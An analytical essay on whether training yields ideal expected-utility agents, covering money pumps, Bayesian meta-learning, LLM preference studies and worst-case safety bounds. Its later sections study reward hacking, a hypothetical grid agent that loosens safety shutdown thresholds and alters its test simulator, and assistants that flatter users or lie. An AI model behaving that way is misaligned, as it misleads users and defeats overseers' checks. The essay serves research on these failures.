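In the AI version of the selection argument, exploitation takes the place of bankruptcy. Suppose a delivery robot prefers depot A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up a minute to swap a depot for one it prefers. If it starts with A, someone can get it to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, leaving it with the depot it started with and three minutes worse off. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that self-improving systems would remove such weaknesses until they maximized expected utility. Others cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove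 that any agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a dominated strategy.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) checked the theorems cited as proof that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem assumes consistent preferences and isn't about exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

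Thornley attacks the assumption of completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person has a gap in their preferences, which expected-utility maximizers never have. If they were merely indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg.

Gaps make a money pump possible but don't force the agent into it. An agent with the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Its preferences never require the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the album. If its strict preferences don't run in circles, and it knows what trades are coming and can plan for them, the rule protects it from every such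 pump and never makes it act against a preference. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, which could be hard for a bounded agent.

One reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off even when nobody exploits them. Suppose a robot cares about time and battery charge, has no exchange rate between them, and accepts an offer only if it improves one without worsening the other. It turns down an offer that saves 10 minutes and uses 1 unit of charge, and later one that saves 10 units and takes 1 minute. Accepting both would have left it 9 minutes and 9 units better off. A robot that valued a unit of charge at one minute would have accepted both, and its preferences would be complete, at least over time and charge. Thornley's agent can accept the pair if it foresees both offers, so the pressure toward complete preferences comes from opportunities that an agent can't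 foresee. The strength of this pressure matters in practice because Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments describe a force pushing agents toward goal-directed behavior. This can be true even if no theorem shows that every agent becomes fully goal-directed.

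The philosopher Adam Bales examined how strong such a force would be in a 2023 critique of the exploitation argument. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, as when Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Yet such companies survive in highly competitive markets. Bales points out that a weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it and is both willing and able to exploit it. A fraudster can also cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Becoming coherent takes effort that might be better spent on learning about the world, and calculating expected utilities exactly is often infeasible. Bales concludes that AI systems are likely to remain exploitable to some degree, though pressure could bring them closer to expected-utility maximizers in situations that come up often or carry a serious risk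 of exploitation.

Bales also argues that the conclusion would do little to predict an agent's behavior even if it were true. The robot that paid to go round in a circle maximizes expected utility if its utility function ranks depot C at 9:00 above A, B at 9:05 above C, and A at 9:10 above B. Any behavior fits some utility function, so predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what it is likely to value, which exploitation arguments don't show.

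I think Grace and Bales agree more than they seem to. Both allow for a pressure towards coherence, and Bales's objections concern where it acts. The pressure should be strongest where incoherence is common and damaging, and the objections leave little reason to expect it in situations an agent has never faced.

### Conditions for a selection argument

Anyone who wants to argue that selection has made some agent nearly ideal needs most of the following to hold.

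| Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| A nearly optimal variant exists | Traders who believe 0.5 and 0.7 when the truth is 0.6 |
| Departures are costly enough for the time available | The firm that loses 0.04% of its profit |
| Selection rewards the behavior in question | The patient trader with wrong beliefs |
| Successful variants pass on what made them successful | Parents with one copy of each gene version |
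| The ranking of variants settles down | Rock–paper–scissors with a twin |
| Future situations resemble past ones | A coin whose bias changes |

The last condition is the hardest to meet for arguments about powerful AI, because they usually concern situations that no system has been through. After 500 rounds with the coin, the trader with the fixed belief of 0.6 was about 18 times as rich as the trader who learned. If the chance of heads then fell to 0.4, the learner would typically catch up after about 155 more rounds, even if it still assumed that the bias never changes. An observer who judged by wealth alone at round 500 would have picked the wrong trader to rely on.

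## Whether training produces near-optimal agents

In the coin market, a trader who learned from each toss ended up poorer than one who had believed the right odds from the start. If the coin had been replaced every ten tosses with one of a different bias, a trader who started learning afresh with each coin would have won. Training an AI system resembles the second case. Developers give a network many different problems and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its average error. This favors networks that adapt quickly to whatever problem they face.

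An ideal agent predicts optimally, acts optimally on its predictions and has one fixed set of preferences. Evidence that a system has one of these properties is not necessarily evidence that it has the others. For example, a weather model can predict well without acting, and a chess program can play very well for a goal that its programmer could change.

### Why predicting many coins leads to Bayes' rule

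*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short mathematical argument for the claim about prediction, for networks with memory. Meta-learning means training a network on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

Suppose each training episode uses a new coin, whose chance of heads θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network is not given θ. Before each toss, it takes the earlier tosses as input and outputs a probability q that the next will be heads. Its loss is −ln q if the toss is heads and −ln(1 − q) if it is tails.

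1. Take one history, such as heads, heads, tails, heads, and collect every training episode that begins that way. Let m be the share of them in which the next toss is heads. The average loss on that toss is

$$L(q) = -m\ln q - (1-m)\ln(1-q)$$

2. The slope of L is −m/q + (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = m. The best prediction is therefore the share m.
3. A coin with bias θ produces a given sequence of h heads and t tails with probability θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. The collected episodes therefore contain coins of each bias in proportion to that number. Bayes' rule gives the same proportions to someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely.
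4. Averaging θ over those coins gives

$$m = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

After three heads and one tail, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is 4/6, or about 67%. The training data already contain the coins in the right proportions, so a network that fits the averages gives this estimate without needing to use Bayes' rule explicitly.

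The size of the incentive depends on how much a predictor can remember. The table gives the average loss per toss over ten tosses.

| Predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always gives 50% | 0.693 |
| Remembers only the last toss | 0.642 |
| Remembers every toss and predicts (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) | 0.585 |
| Knows the coin's bias | 0.500 |

### Where the argument runs out

The second row of the table shows a network with too little capacity. If it can store only the last toss, its best prediction is a 67% chance that the next toss will match, and more training can't improve on that. The ideal coin predictor needs to store only two counts, but the ideal predictor of a conversation might need to store far more than any network can hold.

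Training also stops short of the minimum. The loss is almost flat near the best prediction, like the profit of the firm that charged slightly too much. A network that gives 60% after three heads and one tail, instead of 67%, raises its loss on that toss by only about 0.009. If one prediction in a thousand follows such a history, the average loss rises by about 0.00001. Training therefore does little to correct small errors in rare situations, even when those errors would matter a lot to someone who relied on the prediction.

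Histories that never occur in training add nothing to the loss, so the argument places no limit on what the network predicts after them. Ortega and colleagues give the example of sequences longer than those in training. Even a perfect learner can fail on unfamiliar data. Suppose every training coin has a bias between 45% and 55%. The ideal predictor for those coins never gives heads a probability above 55%, so it always gives tails at least 45%, even for a coin with two heads. This predictor is a perfect Bayesian whose prior rules out the truth, like the robot with the sign error in the off-switch game.

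### Small networks compared with ideal agents

Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 episodes of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its memory after each toss, the points formed nearly the same triangular grid as the pairs of heads and tails counts (h, t) that the ideal predictor stores.

A year later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a fuller test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behavior. Ten were prediction tasks, with sources that included coins, dice and numbers drawn from bell curves. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against playing the one that seems better. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks per task and compared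 each with the ideal agent over 500 episodes.

By the end of training, the networks' predictions and winnings were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal agent's. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently at first but converged on the same behavior.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks worked like the ideal agent internally, by trying to translate each agent's memory states into the other's. After translation, the ideal agent could reproduce a network's outputs well, but a network could not always reproduce the ideal agent's. They suspect that the networks distinguish between histories that call for the same prediction, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' memory states translated well, so similar memory states there are weak evidence of similar reasoning.

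These results are evidence that training can produce near-optimal predictors, and near-optimal agents in very simple settings. Mikulik and colleagues note that the network must be able to represent the ideal policy and that training must converge to it. They expect that either condition may fail in harder tasks, where nobody can calculate the ideal policy for comparison. Acting is also harder to train than predicting. A predictor sees the right answer after every coin toss, but an agent choosing between two slot machines never sees what the other one would have paid, so it has to learn which actions are good at the same time as it learns to infer the odds.

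The result also depends on the objective developers choose, because training moves a network towards the optimum of that objective, which need not be the standard ideal agent. Ideal Bayesian agents maximize only average return and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that instead produce agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

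### Whether language models update like Bayesians

Language models begin with the same kind of training. They learn to predict the next word, and the hidden cause is whatever produced the text (its author, subject and purpose) rather than a coin's bias. The argument applies to the probabilities a model assigns to the next word. What it implies about the probability a model states when asked is less clear, because an answer such as "I'd say 70%" is itself just a string of words to predict. Developers then train chatbots further with other objectives.

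*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had only been pretrained. When given new evidence, larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran harder tests. They first checked whether models' probabilities were consistent. A model that gives one finalist a 60% chance of winning and the other 50% would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Filbry and colleagues built 30 such traps from forecasting questions. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, almost every model fell into more than half of the traps of each kind. When they asked them in one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into three of the 30 traps and its smaller Gemma 4 31B fell into one.

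An ideal agent has a single set of beliefs. The better language models come close to this within a conversation but not across conversations, presumably because their earlier answers don't carry over.

In the next test, models had to identify a protein from experimental results. Each model received the starting probabilities for eight kinds of protein, the exact odds of every possible result and up to six observed results, and then had to update the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues made up the proteins so that they would not be in any model's training data.

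| How the model answered | Result |
|---|---|
| At once, without written reasoning | At least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an ideal agent |
| With reasoning, when a formula gives the answer | Almost exact, and the best model identified proteins as well as the ideal agent |
| With reasoning, when the answer requires simulation | Large errors, including simulation results the model had made up |
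| With reasoning and the ability to run code | About as good as the ideal agent |

The first two rows cover several open models, and the last two cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Newer models may well do better, so the failures are less informative than the successes. The successes show that a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly when it has time, tools and all the relevant odds. In real problems, someone has to supply those odds. Filbry and colleagues approximated that situation with a game of Twenty Questions, checking each model's conclusions against its estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer. The best reasoning model stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for about ten questions.

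Further training can make a small model more Bayesian, but the choice of training signal matters. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends one of three flights to a user, sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. Without further training, its recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. Training on users' true choices raised this to 69%, while training instead on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, raised it to 84%.

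The coin argument implies that the true choices should eventually have been enough to produce good predictions. The shortfall suggests that training ended well before then. The two targets also differ slightly, since the flight with the highest expected utility isn't always the one most likely to be the user's favourite.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The version with 84% accuracy made recommendations about as good as those beliefs allowed. The version with 69% accuracy had more information about the user than it used, so a system's beliefs can be closer to the ideal than its actions.

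Some researchers have aimed at a more ambitious ideal, AIXI's simplicity-weighted predictions, which follow the universal distribution. One of them is Bloem, whose work Cole Wyeth cited in the dispute over agent foundations. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Bloem generated training data by passing random noise through random computations. A network learned more useful things from this data than from the original noise. Bloem also proved that, under carefully controlled conditions, repeating the process brings the data closer to the universal distribution, though it may never reach it. The coin argument explains why a network trained on such data should come to predict somewhat like AIXI. Whether training on ordinary text has the same effect is a separate question.

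### What competent action reveals about an agent

The most useful result about action derives what an agent must know from how well it performs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can see the full state of its surroundings, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. People can give the agent a goal made up of several steps in order, or a choice between two such goals.

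For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the probabilities that govern its surroundings. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate, then for n greater than 1

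$$\bigl|\hat{P} - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The delivery robot illustrates the method. Suppose the bridge is open on 70% of attempts, and the robot can choose between two goals for its next ten attempts: find the bridge open at most r times, or find it open more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect robot chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or less and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can conclude from the robot's choices alone that the bridge is open between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 69.4% to 70.4%.

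Making the robot imperfect makes the switching point only slightly less precise. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, it can choose wrongly at r = 69 and r = 70, where the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed. At any other value, a wrong choice would reduce its chance of success by more than δ allows.

The next table applies the general bound to a transition with a probability of 70%.

| Longest goal n | Perfect agent, δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
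|---|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 20 points | 29 points | 65 points |
| 101 steps | 6.5 points | 9.2 points | 20 points |
| 1,001 steps | 2.0 points | 2.9 points | 6.5 points |

An agent a tenth as successful as a perfect one therefore reveals as much, provided it can handle goals about ten times as long. The bound is weak for rare events. If a transition happens 1% of the time, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could misjudge its probability by about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent that cares only about its next step may not need to know transition probabilities. For example, a robot choosing between two roads for a single trip has to know which one is open more often, but not how often each is open.

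A theorem about perfect agents would cover only the first column. It would leave open whether an agent with δ = 0.01 behaves in nearly the same way or, like the block on the level plane, completely differently. Because this bound includes δ, it shows that the conclusion weakens gradually as δ grows, and how quickly. The expression 1/(2n) did the same for Fisher's sex ratio. People can also put an upper limit on δ by measuring how often an agent succeeds. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so one that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every goal in the set has a δ of 0.2 or less, even if nobody knows what a perfect agent would do.

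The condition is hard to meet because it applies to every goal. A real system may do well at most goals and fail completely at a few, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the estimated probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof doesn't cover this case, and the environment was tiny, but the result suggests that good average performance may be enough.

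The theorem implies less than the paper's title might suggest. It assumes the agent is competent and doesn't show that training produces competent agents. An agent's choices can contain this information even if the agent never uses a model to plan. The agent in the theorem also has no goal of its own, since it pursues whatever goal someone gives it.

### Whether language models have one set of preferences

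Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the missing goal in language models. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which the model preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ that fitted the answers as well as possible:

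$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if two outcomes have means that differ by 1 and standard deviations of 0.7 each, the model should choose the one with the higher mean about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. A model that chose at random between every pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. The largest models had them in under 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up about ten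 American lives to save one Japanese life.

Critics focus on the forced choice. A model that has no preference must still answer, and some models then pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how the models express indifference, and that counting such answers as 50–50 makes the utilities better at predicting other choices. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000.

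That is a good reply to the objection that the answers are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the preferences are complete. An indifferent agent would take the money at $3,001, but an agent with a gap in its preferences, like Thornley's person with the egg and the album, might have no preference even at $4,000. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish the two cases, and both look like ties when the format allows only two answers.

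Letting models decline to choose between two options changes the results a lot. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could decline to rank abstract values they had no clear view on, their remaining rankings predicted their forced choices in the scenarios much better. But when they could also decline in the scenarios, many consistently answered that it depends or that the options were equal, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The models have some firm preferences, but a forced choice makes them appear to have firm preferences about nearly everything.

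The basic finding has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a replication with seven of them, using questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. For every one of the 28 combinations of model and topic, the fitted utilities predicted at least 88.9% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the average was 94.4%. The replication also found a gap between what the models ranked highly and what they did.

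Other work supports the same conclusion. The literature review *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. This doesn't prove that the preferences are empty, since a model might also ignore an incentive because it doesn't believe the offer. The review also describes a study that found only moderate consistency in models' actual choices, and another in which different models professed almost identical values but often acted against them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce the judgments that models make on a user's behalf.

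Even consistent answers would be weak evidence of a goal. Any system that ranks outcomes by a single number will avoid circular rankings, including a program that scores them by how pleasant they sound or how the average person would rate them. A model could have learned such a ranking from text, as it learned to rank cities by population, without being disposed to bring about the highest-ranked outcomes.

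To test for a single stable goal, researchers would have to check whether the same ranking of outcomes predicts what a model does in different conversations and roles, and during long tasks in which acting on that ranking means giving something up. They would also have to separate the model's preferences from its predictions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, describes a way to do this. Researchers ask a model for its decision and the probabilities of the possible outcomes, then infer how undesirable each outcome would have to be for that decision to be the best one. If these inferred values change whenever someone rewords the task, the model may be choosing competently each time without pursuing any one goal.

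## Ideal optimizers as worst-case bounds

Some researchers think it hardly matters whether training produces near-optimal agents. In their view, an ideal optimizer is the most dangerous system possible, so a design that is safe against it is safe against anything weaker. If they are right, theory about ideal agents provides a worst-case bound, a guarantee that no system in a stated class does more than a given amount of harm.

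Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, turned this idea into a design rule in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Designers should imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. If the same code would then do something destructive, that is a bug, however unlikely the scenario. Yudkowsky compares it to NASA finding that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and blow up a rocket. NASA would fix the code even if no such alignment were due for a century. He argues that the case for an AI's safety should not depend on guesses about what it can't find out or do. For example, a plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button assumes that people can react in time. A design that passes the test would detect new abilities itself and pause until someone approved them.

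Cryptographers have proofs of this kind. To send one secret bit with a one-time pad, two people agree on a random key bit beforehand, and the sender flips the message if the key is 1. An eavesdropper who intercepts a 0 knows that the message and key are either both 0 or both 1. But the key was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the intercepted bit carries no information about the message. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

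### One policy or all of them

Let Π be the set of policies an agent could follow, and H(π) the expected harm from policy π. A bound over the whole set covers every member of it:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} H(\pi) \le h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H(\pi)\le h \ \text{ for every } \pi\in\Pi$$

The bound holds whether the agent is brilliant, stupid or random. Shannon's proof gives a bound of this kind because it covers every method of guessing. *The Power of Intelligence* makes the same point about ability, saying that if a superintelligence can't do something, nothing less intelligent can do it either.

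But many safety arguments are about things an ideal agent could do and wouldn't. The ideal maximizer of a given goal follows only one policy in Π, and showing that this policy is harmless leaves the others unchecked. Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A has utility 10 for the agent and does 1 unit of harm, while action B has utility −5 and does 100. An ideal agent always picks A. A weaker agent with the same goal might choose by the softmax rule, which picks an action with probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is its utility and the temperature T measures how error-prone the agent is. It picks B with probability

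$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{15/T}}$$

| Temperature T | Chance of B | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (ideal) | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 5.7 |
| 15 | 27% | 27.6 |
| Unlimited (random choice) | 50% | 50.5 |

The ideal agent's harm of 1 is the lowest in the table, so it can't be an upper bound for the other policies. The only bound that covers every policy is 100, the harm from always choosing B.

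The defence works if we swap the two harms, because the ideal agent then does 100 units of harm by choosing A, while the agent at temperature 5 does about 95. Cryptography resembles this second case. The attacker's goal is to read the message, which is the harm the sender wants to prevent, so the attacker's best policy is also the most harmful one available. The best policy for an AI with some other goal need not be the most harmful one.

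### Designs that only work when the AI is good at its job

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) separates two questions that the worst-case defence treats as one. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being weak, and robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being strong. Garrabrant's example of a failure to scale down is an AI that predicts people and takes only actions that the predicted people would approve of. If its predictions are perfect, it does nothing they would reject, but if they are imperfect, errors can multiply when the system stacks many predicted people, and it may end up pursuing a goal that looks random. If each of 100 stacked predictions has a 99% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

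Any safety argument that relies on the AI's own rationality gives less reason to expect good behavior as the AI becomes less competent. This includes the proof that a rational robot leaves its off switch alone.

Humans' safety methods can fail in the same way. *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, considers the claim that alignment would be solved if researchers could read everything an AI thinks. Even if so, reading most of its thoughts might not solve most of the problem, because the thoughts they miss could contain the dangerous plan.

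Developers can sometimes deal with scaling down by testing whether a component is well above the skill level at which the system would fail. If it is, its imperfections matter less. This is easier than testing for scaling up because the weak system already exists, but it requires knowing roughly where the failure level is. Garrabrant also points out that components' skill levels can shift relative to one another. If one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them for flaws, the system might be safe while the two are evenly matched, then fail when the planner learns to exploit the checker's blind spots.

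### Where more optimization does more harm

The defence is strongest when an AI pursues a flawed measure of what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In AI training, the measure is usually a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the developers' real aims. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the scorer, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs.

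*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but scores the hack highest.

We can work out what happens under best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The hack wins if it turns up at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre answer wins only if all n answers are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The average true quality is therefore

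$$q(n) = 0.4 + 0.5\times 0.98^{\,n} - 0.3\times 0.49^{\,n}$$

| Answers sampled n | Chance that the hack wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality peaks at four samples and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Here the ideal optimizer really is the worst case.

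Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled up to 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller proxy models learned. Gao and colleagues then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's outputs become less like those it started with. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

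$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The second loses its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted runs with up to 60,000.

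A bigger model is not necessarily a stronger optimizer in this sense. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Not every flawed proxy produces a peak in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Answers that score 4 points above average are then, on average, only 2 points better than average, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so more optimization doesn't lower the expected true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount and so ranks all outputs correctly. It also lists four ways the true reward can change as optimization increases: steady improvement, a rise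 then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement.

That last shape is a problem for the worst-case defence because a moderately strong optimizer does worse than both a weak one and an ideal one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and a related method, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. So if a little optimization improves the true reward, the worst result is at one end of the range, and checking both ends is enough. If a little optimization lowers the true reward, the worst result may be in the middle, so that needs checking too.

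### Can anyone tell where the peak is?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the peak to the amount of human feedback. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may diverge by K from its starting point, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Developers should therefore let the optimization budget K grow with the logarithm of the amount of feedback M, because a smaller budget wastes feedback and a larger one risks over-optimizing. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the peak reward well, although for the smallest proxy it did no better than a plain logarithm. It implies that 500 times as much feedback raised the achievable gain by only about 40%.

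Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The scaling laws show that the peak can be predictable within a setup researchers have already measured. But Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which is the case that worries Maier and colleagues.

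*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states conditions under which an AI is dangerous because it is competent. In the paper's example, an agent maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. An agent acting at random would get hardly any changes accepted. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed.

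Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information a designer must supply to make such an agent safe. Suppose performance runs from 0 to 1, optimizing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, safety requires 0.5, and even a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome in at most one environment in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or only 300 kilobytes. They expect realistic figures to be vastly higher, since describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. An extended version assumes only that it reveals nothing outside a cluster of similar outcomes. People's values are more regular than that, so whether the information required is prohibitive depends on how well an AI can generalize from some outcomes to others.

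Even under these conditions, the ideal maximizer of a wrong goal isn't the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent maximizing the exact opposite of what the designer wants would typically do far worse. They also prove that an agent with a suitable but very imperfect proxy can do better than one that has no information, if its optimization is limited enough. They call this result Goldilocks' law.

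### Optimizing well on false beliefs

Yudkowsky's thought experiment gives the AI perfect knowledge, so it can't show what an agent would do if it optimized well from false beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents using a theory of misspecified learning from economics.

In their model of flattery, an assistant can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and it wants approval. Its picture of the world has a single dial θ: it thinks that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. It can't conceive that users might like both. If the true approval rates are p_S for agreement and p_H for honesty, and the assistant agrees on a share s of occasions, the setting that best fits its experience is

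$$\theta^* = s\,p_S + (1-s)(1-p_H)$$

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. An assistant that always agrees sets θ to 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. An assistant with accurate beliefs would be honest. An assistant that started by choosing between the two at random would also become honest, because its evidence would put θ at 0.4. Even while choosing at random, it would win approval 70% of the time, compared with the 60% that the perfect optimizer gets by always agreeing.

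An assistant with correct beliefs does best by being honest whenever p_H exceeds p_S. With the single dial, only honesty can last if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. If both are below one half, the assistant can switch back and forth forever.

Xu and colleagues also model deception. Suppose a successful lie is worth 10 to an agent, honesty 6 and getting caught −10. If liars get caught 40% of the time, lying is worth 2 on average and honesty is better. But if the agent can't imagine a risk above 10%, experience raises its estimate only to 10%. It then values lying at 8 and lies indefinitely. More computing power wouldn't help, since the agent already chooses perfectly given what it can believe. If it could imagine a risk above 20%, constant lying would no longer be stable.

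Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. The results support the predicted patterns of behavior more than the explanation for them, because a model could flatter users for reasons other than a belief with one adjustable parameter. But the mathematics alone is enough to challenge the worst-case defence. An agent can maximize flawlessly and still do worse than a careless one, so a design that is safe with a well-informed ideal agent may be unsafe with a misinformed one.

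### When a bound is too pessimistic

Bounds that cover every case can be far too pessimistic about typical ones. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, finds the best solution to problems such as supplying shops at the lowest cost. It moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, improving at each step. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 50 variables, at a million corners a second, that would take about 36 years. On practical problems, the number of steps usually grows roughly in proportion to the problem's size, and industry has relied on the algorithm for decades. In the early 2000s Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng helped to explain why, by proving that slight random changes to the numbers in any problem make the expected running time manageable.

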